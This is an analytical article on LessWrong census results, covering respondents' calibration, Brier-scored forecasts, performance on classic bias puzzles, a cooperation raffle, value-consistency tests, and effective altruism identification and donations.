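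People with closer ties to the community did a little better on both measures. So did people with high scores on IQ or college admission tests:

| Group in 2014 | People | Expected minus actual right answers | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Active in the community in person | 171 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Had read the Sequences | 357 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| High test scores | 260 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
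| Had attended a workshop by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | 91 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| At least 1,000 karma | 127 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

These differences are small. The user combined nine signs of involvement into one measure, which had a correlation of −0.085 with overconfidence. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence. It also doesn't show that the community teaches calibration, because people who already judge their own knowledge well may be more likely to read the Sequences or pay for a workshop.

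Another reader scored each answer by the logarithm of the probability the person gave to the truth. On this scale, giving 1% to a correct answer loses two points, and giving it 0% loses infinitely many. The worst finite score was −18, but it seems to have come from someone who got nine questions right and typed "1" to mean 100%. People who made this mistake had also entered tiny probabilities for the many-worlds interpretation, so good calibration appeared to go with belief in it. The link reversed when the reader dropped the 30 lowest scorers. Alexander deleted his own finding about many-worlds from the post because he considered it an artifact.

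### Trouble with the questions

The 2016 census could have tested these results on a larger sample. Its organisers wanted questions that got steadily harder and that a person could attempt with a basic science education and rough arithmetic. But namespace spent many hours trying to get the answers into a readable format, and apologised in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) for being unable to analyse them. Another user, Houshalter, analysed them separately.

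Some of the questions were also flawed. The numerical questions at first had no margin of error, and Alexander pointed out that people asked for the size of a football would have to judge whether their answer was right to the exact centimetre. The organisers then added margins where they made sense. Another question was about things that had ever been in circulation, but one respondent naturally took it to mean things in circulation now. He said that with clearer wording he would have given a higher number with less confidence.

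In 2023 Screwtape asked how much NASA's Mars rover Opportunity weighed. The answer was 185 kg, and guesses from about 167 to 203 kg counted as correct. Only 54 of 467 people (12%) guessed within that range, although the mean stated confidence was 22%. The median guess was 300 kg, and a quarter of people guessed 1,000 kg or more. Some may have been thinking of the total launch mass, which was 1,063 kg, though Screwtape said he hadn't meant it as a trick question.

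Respondents did even worse in 2024, when Screwtape asked for the number of interconnected rail stations in the Tokyo metropolis, which Wikipedia gave as 882. None of the 242 people who answered came within 10%, a range that included both 800 and 900. Their mean confidence was 20%, so about 47 should have been right if they were well calibrated. Screwtape admitted that it was a bad question, since people could reasonably disagree about what counts as greater Tokyo or as an interconnected station.

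A respondent can be overconfident about what a question means as well as about the facts. Someone who knows the launch mass and is 90% sure of it should still allow for the question meaning something else. But if the organiser worded the question badly, the result reflects that wording as much as the respondents' judgement.

### Why one question isn't enough

Asking more people doesn't fix a calibration test that has only one question, because many of them make the same mistake. Suppose everyone in a group answers ten questions with 20% confidence, and they all get the same two right and the other eight wrong. The group is perfectly calibrated over the ten questions, but on any one of them it looks either underconfident or overconfident.

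The size of this effect depends on how strongly respondents' results are linked. Let p be the share of n people who should be right if they are well calibrated, and let r be the correlation between two people's results across many questions of the same kind. The typical distance between the actual share and p on a single question is then

√(p(1 − p) × (r + (1 − r)/n)).

For the rover question, p is 0.22 and n is about 460. If people's results were independent, r would be zero and the typical distance would be 2 percentage points, so a gap of 11 points would be clear evidence of overconfidence. If r is only 0.1, the typical distance is 13 points, and a well-calibrated group would often miss by 11 points. Even the Tokyo result would then be only about one and a half times the typical distance. Nobody has measured r for the census, but the Bayes question suggests it isn't zero.

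The direction of the shared mistake also changes from one question to the next. The median guess was more than 60% too high for the rover and 77% too low for the stations. In 2022, the median guess for Canada's population in 1970 was almost exactly right after Screwtape corrected the units. Asking each person dozens of unrelated questions would let these mistakes cancel out, but would make an already long questionnaire much longer.

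### The Brier score

In 2023 Screwtape added several forecasts that he could check within about a year. He scored them with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities a person gave and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of questions, p is the probability given for each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for being certain and right every time to 1 for being certain and wrong every time.

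Suppose someone gives two events an 80% chance each and only one of them happens. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for the event that happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for the one that didn't, for an average of 0.34. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

People get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a person who says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A person who exaggerates and says 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than someone who says 50%.

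A Brier score measures knowledge as well as calibration, and it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. When Screwtape wondered what a normal score would be, a reader replied that there was no such thing. A score of 0.2 would be terrible for predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but it could be very good for events that take almost everyone by surprise.

### The 2023 forecasts, a year later

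Screwtape scored six probabilities. Four were forecasts made in December 2023:

- whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024;
- whether the Dow Jones share index would be higher on 1 July 2024 than on 1 December 2023;
- whether by May 2024 an AI model at least as capable as GPT-4 would make things up no more often than human experts do;
- whether Hamas would still rule Gaza by June 2024.

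The others were each person's confidence in their guess about the rover and the probability they gave that their IQ was above the census median. Only 127 people had answered the IQ question, which is the main reason just 80 answered all six.

| Group | People | Mean Brier score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered all six | 80 | 0.213 | 0.075 |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 35 | 0.212 | 0.075 |
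| More than five years in the community | 39 | 0.202 | 0.059 |
| Attends meetups regularly | 12 | 0.214 | 0.051 |
| Organises meetups regularly | 3 | 0.219 | 0.013 |
| Member of the Guild of the Rose | 5 | 0.232 | 0.058 |

At least three quarters of the 80 people scored below 0.25, which is better than someone who says 50% every time. This was easy to do, because most people knew that their guess about the rover was probably wrong. A person who gave that guess a 10% chance of being right, got it wrong and said 50% for everything else would have scored 0.21, slightly better than the average respondent.

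The difference between groups could easily be due to chance. The table compares each group with a total that includes it, so it is fairer to compare the group with everybody else. The 45 people who hadn't read nearly all of the Sequences had a mean score of 0.214, only 0.002 worse than the 35 who had. With samples this small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.017.

The gap is larger for time in the community. The 41 people with five years or less had a mean of 0.224, which is 0.022 worse than the veterans'. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Screwtape would need around 180 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of that size.

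More respondents wouldn't make up for having only six questions, though. A gap of 0.022 in the average score comes to 0.13 over all six, and a single shared opinion could account for that. If veterans had given GPT-5 a 45% chance and the others 58%, their scores on that question alone would differ by 0.13.

Screwtape didn't trust the differences either. The best individual score, 0.088, came from someone who had read less than a quarter of the Sequences and had been in the community for under two years. The worst, 0.443, came from someone who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

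#### Would GPT-5 come out in 2024?

How well calibrated respondents appear can depend a lot on one event, such as the release of GPT-5. The 471 people who answered the GPT-5 question gave a mean probability of 56%, with a median of 60% and quartiles of 40% and 75%. OpenAI didn't release the model until August 2025.

Someone who said 56% would therefore score 0.56² = 0.31 on this question. The average score across all 471 people was higher because squaring gives extra weight to the most confident wrong answers. The average equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, or 0.56² + 0.248² = 0.375. If GPT-5 had come out in time, the average would have been 0.44² + 0.248² = 0.255.

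The timing of one product launch therefore changed the average score on this question by 0.12, and the average over all six by about 0.02, which is roughly the gap between veterans and everyone else. Respondents thought a release was more likely than not, and it didn't happen in time, but this is little evidence about their calibration, since events with a 56% chance fail to happen 44% of the time.

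### Guessing their own rank

The IQ question tests whether people overrate themselves compared with other respondents. Screwtape asked respondents for the probability that their reported IQ was higher than that of more than half of the people taking the census. If everyone had reported an IQ, about half would be above the median, so the average probability should be about 50%. A much higher average would suggest that respondents overrate themselves.

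The mean was 47% in 2023 (127 people) and 54% in 2024 (62 people). Both are close enough to 50% that the difference could be chance, so respondents don't seem to overrate themselves, at least when they know that other respondents also report very high scores.

But if the many respondents who reported no IQ have lower IQs on average, more than half of the people who answered are above the true median and should have been more confident. An average near 50% also doesn't show that individuals know where they stand, since it would be the same if high and low scorers had swapped answers. An analyst could check whether they do by comparing each person's probability with their reported IQ in the public files.

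In 2024 Screwtape also asked how comfortable people felt using calibration as a skill. Of 196 people, 21% were very comfortable, 53% were somewhat comfortable and 26% were not comfortable at all. He reported that people who had attended a full CFAR workshop were more comfortable than people who had never been to one, but his figures contain an error. They put 81 people without CFAR training in the "not at all" group, while only 51 respondents in total gave that answer. The breakdown is almost identical to the one for another skill, so he probably counted the wrong column.

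### Compared with forecasters and the public

Researchers have often found that people are overconfident on tests like these. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events, tested its participants' political knowledge and compared their average confidence with the share of answers they got right. The user who combined the 2014 questions measured overconfidence in the same way. His impression was that LessWrong's gap of four percentage points was smaller than the gaps in published research, but he didn't have the published figures available.

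The two tests can't show which group is better calibrated, because they differed in difficulty. The project's participants got 76% of their questions right on average, compared with 44% for LessWrong users in 2014. As Alexander's results showed, people can look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones even if their judgement is the same on both.

The philosophy paper *Being Rational and Being Wrong* challenges the common inference from such tests that people are more confident than their evidence justifies. On the Bayes question, for example, someone who knew roughly when the essay appeared could reasonably guess a birth date decades too late. Their confidence could have been justified by what they knew, even though most people who reasoned that way were wrong.

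Screwtape roughly compared the 2023 forecasts with those on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on future events. In his early 2024 write-up, he thought that respondents broadly agreed with the market about Gaza but were more optimistic than the market about AI models that rarely make things up, giving them a mean probability of 28%. He didn't publish a Brier score for the market. He also considered paying a sample of online workers to answer the same questions, which would have let him compare respondents directly with people outside the community.

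## Do respondents avoid common reasoning errors?

Respondents make fewer of the classic reasoning errors than the students in the original experiments, but still make many. The best evidence comes from the 2012 census, in which about 1,100 people answered questions that CFAR, a workshop organisation, had adapted from psychology research. On the hardest puzzle, 46% of respondents were right, compared with 13% of students at a Canadian university. Screwtape has tried other tests in recent censuses, but his samples were too small to show much.

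### Five questions from psychology

Dan, a CFAR researcher who posts on the forum as Unnamed, chose the 2012 questions. He wanted errors he could detect by giving everyone the same form, and he preferred ones the forum hadn't discussed in detail. His analysis, which LessWrong's index lists as *Participation in the LW Community Associated with Less Bias*, appeared on 9 December 2012, two days after Alexander's main results.

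Dan also wanted to know whether the most involved members did best. He combined karma, time in the community, meetup attendance, reading of the Sequences and how actively people used the site into one measure of involvement, then compared the top third with the bottom third:

| Question | Original study | All respondents | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage puzzle: right answer | 13% | 46% | 31% | 58% |
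| Hospital puzzle: right answer | 22% | 84% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose $75 in 60 days over $55 today | about 47% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Chose the drug that the decoy doesn't favour | unknown | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Anchoring: effect of a random number (0 is none) | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In the marriage puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

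In the hospital puzzle, a large hospital has 45 births a day and a small one has 15. Respondents have to say which has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are girls. The answer is the small one, because small samples stray further from the average. It should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25.

One question tests impatience by asking respondents to choose between $55 now and $75 in two months. Taking the $55 means giving up a 36% return. Some commenters defended that choice, arguing that the extra $20 may not be worth the nuisance of keeping track of a future payment. So few respondents chose the $55 that the question couldn't distinguish involved members from the rest.

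The drug question is the weakest of the five. A patient has 100 migraines a year. Drug A prevents 70 of them for $350, drug B prevents 50 for $100 and drug C prevents 40 for $100. Drug C is a decoy, plainly worse than B, and its presence tends to make B look more attractive. A proper test needs a second group that chooses between A and B alone, and Dan didn't have one. He assumed that less biased people would choose A more often. But there is also a good argument for A, since the extra $250 prevents 20 more migraines at $12.50 each. Involved members may just have been more likely to do that calculation, as Dan acknowledged.

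#### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to estimate too close to an irrelevant number. Respondents got a random number from 000 to 999, said whether the world's tallest redwood was taller or shorter than that many feet, and then guessed its height.

The psychologists who devised the redwood question had given one group an anchor of 180 feet and another an anchor of 1,200. The average guesses were 282 and 844 feet, so the guesses moved by (844 − 282) / (1,200 − 180) = 0.55 feet for each foot of difference in the anchor. Among the 578 American respondents to the census, the figure was 0.14. (Dan left out other countries because many people there don't think in feet.)

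Comparing 0.14 with 0.55 overstates LessWrong's advantage, because the original participants had less reason to think the number was arbitrary. Studies that presented the number as random found effects of about 0.3, so the effect on LessWrong was roughly half that size. One commenter thought most users would recognise an anchoring test as soon as they saw a random number followed by a request for an estimate. If so, recognising the test reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

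The guesses were also very noisy. Another user found that they correlated more strongly with respondents' own height (−0.35) than with the random number (0.08). A few people who entered their height in the wrong units and guessed wildly about the tree could have caused the correlation with height.

#### Other explanations for the 2012 results

Chance can't explain the link between involvement and less biased answers. Across the first four questions, people who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave the less biased answer 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had never heard of them. Among the most involved third of respondents, 52% got the marriage, money and hospital questions all correct, twice the share among the least involved third.

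Intelligence explains only a little of the gap between the top and bottom thirds, according to Dan's analysis. Adjusting for test scores shrank the gap from 27 to 24 percentage points on the marriage puzzle and from 18 to 16 on the hospital puzzle. But respondents reported their own scores, and about a quarter gave none. Adjusting for such a poor measure of intelligence removes only part of its effect. Dan also extended the trend down to an IQ of 100 and estimated that a respondent at that level would still do better than the original participants. That estimate is shaky because hardly anyone in the sample reported an IQ near 100.

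Perhaps involved members just tried harder. One user tested this by counting the questions people left blank. Those who solved the marriage puzzle skipped 16.7 on average and those who got it wrong skipped 17.7, a difference small enough to be chance. But someone can answer every question without thinking much, so this doesn't rule out effort.

A more serious possibility is that some respondents already knew the answers. One commenter believed the marriage puzzle had come up on the forum before, and proposed adding a box for people who had seen it. The hospital puzzle comes from a famous paper that anyone interested in biases might have read. Involvement made a large difference on both puzzles, whose answers can be learned, but Dan detected no difference on anchoring, where there is no answer to learn. This would be expected if the community mostly teaches people to recognise particular problems,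 although the anchoring test was also less precise.

### The prize game of 2013

At the end of the 2013 census, Alexander added a raffle in which people could cooperate or defect. A cooperator got one entry and a defector got four, but the prize was $60 multiplied by the share of people who cooperated. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, because each person gains by defecting whatever the others do, but if everyone defects there is no prize.

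Of the 1,389 people who chose whether to cooperate or defect, 995 (71.6%) cooperated, which made the prize about $43. Cooperators got one entry each and the 394 defectors got four each, for a total of 2,571. A cooperator's expected winnings were 1.7 cents and a defector's were 6.7 cents, so cooperating cost each person about five cents on average.

With so little at stake, people's choices reflect their mood more than their reasoning. In the comments on *2013 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2013), where Alexander had posted the form, one person found the reward too small to justify thinking about the ethics. Another, who normally believed firmly in cooperation, defected because it seemed a low-stakes chance to try something different. Two people defected to save money for CFAR, which they thought was paying. Alexander explained that he was paying for the prize himself and wanted the winner to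 enjoy it. One of the two then came to favor cooperating but could no longer change the answer.

Some users looked for a selfish reason to cooperate. If many other people reason exactly as you do, they will probably make the same choice, and your defection would come with theirs. Let C be the number of people who will cooperate regardless, D the number who will defect regardless, and X the number whose choice will match yours. Leaving out a factor common to both, your expected winnings are

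(C + X) / (C + X + 4D) if you cooperate, and 4C / (C + 4D + 4X) if you defect.

With the actual 394 defectors, cooperating is the better choice only if about 580 of the 995 cooperators would have defected if you had. It seems unlikely that so many people's decisions would match yours in this way, especially given how varied their reasons were.

Another user had advised everyone to choose at random, with an 80% chance of cooperating, then found that his calculation was wrong. He defected after drawing a high random number and won the raffle.

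Cooperation correlated weakly with support for feminism (0.15) and for a higher minimum wage (0.09). Alexander suggested that left-wing views are a form of self-sacrifice for well-off white men, citing the fact that the correlation with feminism fell to 0.04 among women. But the sample had only 161 women, too few to distinguish 0.04 from 0.15 reliably, and the correlation with support for a higher minimum wage didn't fall among them.

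Respondents were poor at predicting one another. Alexander asked them for a range they were 90% sure would contain the share of cooperators, but only 346 of 647 ranges (53%) did. Respondents were slightly unlucky, because the average range ended at 72.0%, just above the true figure.

### The conjunction test of 2024

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the standard example, they read that Linda cares about racial equality and has joined anti-nuclear protests. Many then think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The rule they break is

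P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Screwtape's results post states this inequality backwards, but he applied it the right way round when he read the results.

In December 2024 he asked for forecasts about tariffs under Donald Trump and spending cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). He expected people who saw both versions of the questions to guess what he was doing, so he split respondents by whether their date of birth was odd or even. One group gave a probability for each event, and the other gave a single probability that both would happen. He wrote the questions in ROT13, a letter-swapping code, presumably so that people wouldn't read the ones meant for the other group.

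The average was 36.4% for tariffs (102 people), 23.1% for the cuts (101 people) and 25.9% for both together (121 people). Since both together can't be more likely than the cuts alone, Screwtape suspected some conjunction fallacy. But different people answered the two questions, and two random groups rarely have exactly the same average. The standard deviation was 18.9 points in each group, so the standard error of the gap is

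√(18.9² / 101 + 18.9² / 121) ≈ 2.5 points.

The 2.8-point gap is barely larger than that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, and the median answer was 20% in both groups.

Screwtape also looked at the people he thought most likely to reason well. The table gives average probabilities in per cent, with the number of people in brackets:

| Group | Cuts alone | Tariffs and cuts | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
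|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23.1 (101) | 25.9 (121) | +2.8 | 2.5 |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 22.7 (45) | 19.1 (48) | −3.6 | 3.5 |
| More than five years in the community | 17.1 (38) | 22.2 (59) | +5.2 | 3.4 |
| Attends meetups regularly | 31.4 (15) | 20.1 (22) | −11.3 | 7.2 |
| Organises meetups regularly | 22.5 (4) | 11.3 (6) | −11.2 | 7.9 |
| Member of the Guild of the Rose | 11.6 (5) | 5.2 (3) | −6.4 | 5.5 |
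| Had attended a full CFAR workshop | 13.6 (5) | 27.3 (10) | +13.7 | 8.0 |

No gap in the table is as large as two standard errors. Screwtape tentatively concluded that reading the Sequences is associated with avoiding the fallacy, but a gap of 3.6 points with a standard error of 3.5 is no better evidence than the gap in the opposite direction for the whole sample.

A negative gap doesn't prove that a group reasons well, either. If the Sequences readers had thought tariffs and cuts were unrelated, their average for both together should have been around 10%. Their 19% makes sense only if they thought cuts would nearly always come with tariffs. They may have thought so because the same administration would be behind both, but they could also have overrated the combination by too little for the test to detect.

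A direct comparison between the readers and everyone else is the most favorable to the Sequences. Removing the readers from the totals leaves averages of about 23.5% for the cuts and 30.4% for both, an excess of 6.9 points. The two groups' gaps differ by 10.5 points, or 2.1 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in thirty tries. That would be interesting if it were the only comparison, but Screwtape made six, and the chance of at least one such result among six independent comparisons is nearly one in five.

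The 2023 census had instead given everyone every question, including a combined one about catastrophe and global warming. That design can show when an individual's answers contradict each other, which the split test can't, but it also lets people notice the connection between the questions and adjust their answers. That year's catastrophe question also had a misleading heading, which could make people look illogical when they had only misread the question.

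### Four prices that should agree

Screwtape's most original test, also from 2024, checked whether people's values are consistent. Suppose someone thinks two bicycles are a fair swap for a laptop, two laptops for an old car and two old cars for a bicycle, in either direction. A trader could give this person one bicycle for two cars, then one of the cars for two laptops, then one of the laptops for two bicycles, and come out ahead every time. Economists and philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

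He scattered four questions through the census that formed a loop of this kind. With the median answers, they were:

- how much a monthly subscription to LessWrong would be worth ($5);
- how much the person would pay for five extra IQ points ($20,000);
- how many IQ points they would give up to use AI chatbots for a year (0.65);
- how valuable a month of LessWrong is compared with a month of chatbots (0.9 times as valuable).

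The last three answers imply a price for LessWrong. At $20,000 for five points, one point is worth $4,000, so a year of chatbots is worth 0.65 × $4,000 = $2,600, or about $217 a month. A month of LessWrong should then be worth 0.9 × $217, or about $195, which is 39 times the stated price of $5.

Screwtape did this calculation separately for each of the 73 people who answered all four questions with a number. The median person's two prices for LessWrong differed by a factor of 33, with quartiles of 8 and 167. The most consistent person's prices differed by a factor of 1.33.

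One objection is that the questions didn't match. A subscription price makes people think of what websites usually charge, while the IQ question makes them think about what they would give up. One respondent rated LessWrong as 100 times as valuable as chatbots but added that he wouldn't pay 100 times what he was paying for them. People often get far more from a product than it costs, so a low subscription price needn't be irrational. The mismatch could easily account for much of the discrepancy.

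Screwtape himself raised another objection, that the value of a thing depends on how much of it a person has. A fifth extra IQ point may be worth less than the first, and giving up $20,000 is much more painful than giving up $5. He replied that he could still name a reasonable price for an apple even though he would soon stop wanting more of them. For typical answers, the objection increases the inconsistency. If people would pay more per point for a small gain than for a large one, the 0.65 points are worth more than $2,600, and the implied price of LessWrong rises further above $5.

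A commenter also wanted Screwtape to drop people with wild answers. He kept them because strange values can still be consistent. Someone might think a laptop is worth a million bicycles, a bicycle is worth one car and a car is worth a millionth of a laptop. Those values are very odd, but they don't contradict each other, so the person can't be exploited. In any case, a few extreme people hardly affect the median.

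Nobody has put the test's four questions to the general public, so a factor of 33 might be unusually good or unusually bad. At least one respondent noticed on the fourth question that his earlier answers had been wildly inconsistent and declined to give a number. If others did the same, the results exclude some of the people who were best at spotting such inconsistencies.

### Leaving too late

A less formal question from 2024 was about status quo bias. Screwtape asked people to think of times when they had been unhappy where they were but worried that they would regret leaving. The median respondent reported no times when they should have stayed and two when they should have left sooner. About 100 people answered each part.

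He took this as a sign that people change course too rarely. He also cited an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, in which participants tossed a coin to decide whether to make a change in their lives. Those who followed the coin and made the change were happier six months later. Screwtape wondered whether a coin beating people's own judgement would be the ultimate refutation of rationality as a project.

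The census answers only weakly support his view, because they depend on hindsight. People who left a bad job know they were happier afterwards, but people who stayed in a decent one rarely find out what leaving would have been like. The answers also can't show whether rationalists are better or worse at this than other people.

### Does taking part make people more rational?

If involved members do reason better, they may have done so before they joined. Screwtape compared the problem to testing a push-up club. Its members can probably do more push-ups than other people, but people who like push-ups are more likely to join and keep coming. He said he couldn't realistically test the effect of membership by paying online workers to spend six years on LessWrong.

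For 2012, selection and familiarity with the puzzles are the main alternatives to a real improvement. For 2024, the more basic difficulty is that the groups may not differ at all. The loop of prices gave these results:

| Group | People | Median factor between the two prices |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered all four | 73 | 33 |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 36 | 38 |
| More than five years in the community | 36 | 21 |
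| Attends meetups regularly | 17 | 42 |
| Organises meetups regularly | 7 | 42 |
| Had attended a full CFAR workshop | 8 | 20 |
| Member of the Guild of the Rose | 2 | 19 |

People's answers varied so much that chance would typically shift the median of a group of 36 by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and the median of a group of eight by a factor of almost 3, so none of these differences is meaningful on its own.

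The groups' rankings also differ between tests. People with CFAR training had the worst gap on the conjunction test but one of the lowest factors on this one. Sequences readers did well on the conjunction test but slightly worse than average here. If any of these activities made people much more rational, its participants should do better on most tests.

Screwtape compared these six groups on conjunctions and prices, and five of them (all but the CFAR group) on Brier scores, for a total of seventeen comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of them should look significant by chance. He called the exercise a fishing expedition and the conjunction results a "house of cards". He was also suspicious of how well meetups did on the conjunction test, because his job is to organise them.

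Respondents' own reports are more favourable. Of the 14 people who had attended a full CFAR workshop and answered the question, 79% felt at least somewhat comfortable with "units of exchange", a CFAR technique for putting different goods on a common scale, compared with 58% of the 169 people without CFAR training. But people can feel comfortable with a technique without being good at it, and those who liked this one may have been more willing to say they were comfortable with it.

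Dan had tried to get closer to everyday life in *Practical Benefits of Rationality*, his January 2014 analysis of the 2013 census. He asked how much people had benefited from being part of the community and measured how often they added useful techniques to their repertoire. Both measures still relied on self-reports.

One critic of the 2012 analysis doubted that survey puzzles measure what matters. Through LessWrong he had met impressively rational people, and about as many who were terrible at reasoning about their own lives and didn't realize it. He expected the second group to score very well on the test because they were good at not being obviously wrong. The census data cannot be used to check his impression, but his doubt is a good reason not to treat a high score on the marriage puzzle as evidence of sound decisions.

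### The tests in the 2025 census

Screwtape wanted the 2025 census to double as an annual evaluation of whether the community was making progress. He accepted that a questionnaire can't capture all of rationality, but thought that if rationality is a real skill, some parts of it should be testable, and experts should beat newcomers by a margin that is obvious on a chart. He also thought people with no interest in the skill would be a useful comparison group. He had published no results by June 2026.

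His list of likely tests included the conjunction fallacy, another loop of values, more forecasts, brainstorming, and conformity (whether people go along with a clearly wrong majority). For the brainstorming question, respondents had 60 seconds to think of ways to make music with things that aren't instruments. One respondent couldn't tell whether to enter the ideas or just the number of ideas.

The new loop used the same wording throughout, which deals with the main objection to the old one. Respondents said how many month-long holidays and how many random human lives they would trade for a sports car. A commenter complained that the answer depended on the car and how much a person liked their job. Screwtape replied that each person could imagine any car, as long as they imagined the same one in every question. He considers consistent values an essential part of rationality. But some respondents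 may refuse to answer the question about human lives or answer it in protest, which would look the same as inconsistency.

The census also included a cancer-screening question, a standard test of whether people account for how rare a disease is. It gave a false-positive rate of 8%. Suppose, for example, that 1% of people have the cancer and the test detects 90% of cases. Of 1,000 people, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 79 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 10% chance of having cancer, although many people would guess 90%.

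One respondent found the form's explanation of "false positive" confusing. The form correctly described the false positive rate as how often the test is positive when there is no cancer, but readers can easily confuse this with the share of positive results that are wrong, which is about 90% in the example. Someone who mixed up the two could get the problem wrong even if they understood that tests for rare diseases produce many false alarms.

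## Do they give their money and careers to effective altruism and AI safety?

About a quarter of respondents to the 2024 census called themselves effective altruists without qualification, and nearly as many said they belonged to the AI alignment community. Far fewer had given large sums or built a career around either. The typical respondent had donated $300 to charity in the past year, and 15% worked in or were studying AI of any kind.

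### How many call themselves effective altruists?

Alexander first asked LessWrong users whether they were effective altruists in 2013, when the movement was still small. He offered only "yes" and "no". Since 2023 Screwtape has asked whether people consider themselves members of the effective altruism community, with "sorta" as a third option, and the blog's survey has a similar question:

| Survey | Yes | Sorta | No | People who answered |
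|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2013 | 35% | – | 65% | 1,351 |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 542 |
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 26% | 31% | 43% | 265 |
| ACX survey, 2025 | 12% | 33% | 55% | 5,530 |

In 2013, the figure was 35% among those who answered the question. The published figure of 28.6% is almost identical to the one for 2023, but it is a share of everyone who took the census, including 286 people who skipped the question.

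Even the corrected figure is hard to compare with the later ones, because people who would now say "sorta" had to choose yes or no in 2013. If about one in five of the 2023 "sorta" group would have chosen yes, identification was the same in both years. If half would have, identification rose to 46%.

People on the forum identify less strongly with effective altruism than with rationalism. In 2023 Screwtape also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well several labels fitted them. The median was 6 for "rationalist" and 4 for "effective altruist". About 470 people rated each label, and 78% gave "rationalist" a 5 or more, compared with 44% for "effective altruist".

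Readers of Alexander's blog are less than half as likely as forum users to answer yes when asked if they are effective altruists, but about as likely to answer "sorta". Even so, 656 people answered yes in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten results, compared with 69 in the forum's census.

### Did the collapse of FTX change anything?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Some people may have stopped calling themselves effective altruists as a result, but the census can't show whether they did, because it has no measurement from shortly before the collapse.

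LessWrong's index of survey posts includes one from 7 November 2022 in which a user asked about a census for that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy four days later. Screwtape didn't open the "2022" census until the end of January 2023, so it too was taken after the collapse.

The 71.2% of people counted as effective altruists in *2022 Survey Results* is not directly comparable with the 28% in the following year's survey, so the difference doesn't show that the movement lost supporters on the forum. In 2022 people ticked boxes for the communities they belonged to, and the 71.2% is a share of the roughly 104 people who ticked at least one. The 74 effective altruists were 40% of all 186 respondents. That falls between the 28% who said yes in 2023 and the 63% who said either yes or "sorta", which is about what we would expect if only the survey form had changed.

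The 2023 and 2024 censuses used the same wording, and identification fell slightly between them. The share answering yes fell by two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share answering either yes or "sorta" fell from 63% to 57%. With random samples of these sizes, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. The fall may be a delayed reaction to the Bankman-Fried case, since he received his prison sentence between the two censuses. It may also reflect a change in who answered, since the sample had halved.

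The blog's survey is a better place to look, since it had more than 8,000 respondents in 2020, well before FTX collapsed. If the 2020 file contains the same question as the 2025 one, an analyst could compare the answers in a few minutes. But any change could also reflect other things that happened to effective altruism in those five years.

### How much do they give?

At least a quarter of the people who answered the question about charity in each of these censuses had given nothing in the past year:

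| Census | Median donation | Third quartile | Mean donation | People who gave a figure | Median income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $50 | $400 | $1,181 | 1,231 | $37,000 |
| 2022 | $100 | $3,300 | $4,879 | 115 | $70,000 |
| 2023 | $100 | $2,000 | $10,733 | 298 | $60,000 |
| 2024 | $300 | $5,000 | $7,085 | 160 | $65,000 |

The median donation has always been well under 1% of the median income. This doesn't quite show that the typical respondent gives less than 1%, because the person with the median income may not be the one who made the median donation. Still, most respondents clearly give far less than 10% of their income, the share that many effective altruists aim for.

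Giving in the top quarter has changed much more than giving in the middle. The minimum needed to be in the top quarter of donors rose from $400 in 2013 to $5,000 in 2024. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase, since American prices rose by about a third over the period.

Screwtape was puzzled by the high incomes in 2022 and guessed that earlier, larger surveys had included more average earners, who pulled the figure down. He later settled on age as a simpler explanation. In 2012 he was a student with a part-time job in university IT support, and ten years later he was a software engineer in a major American city. Many respondents have probably followed a similar path. About 40% of them were students in 2013, compared with 19% in 2024. People who have left university have more to give, so donations could have risen without anyone becoming more generous.

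#### One very large gift

The mean donation in 2023 was over a hundred times the median. That mean implies that the 298 people gave about $3.2 million in total, and one person gave at least two fifths of it.

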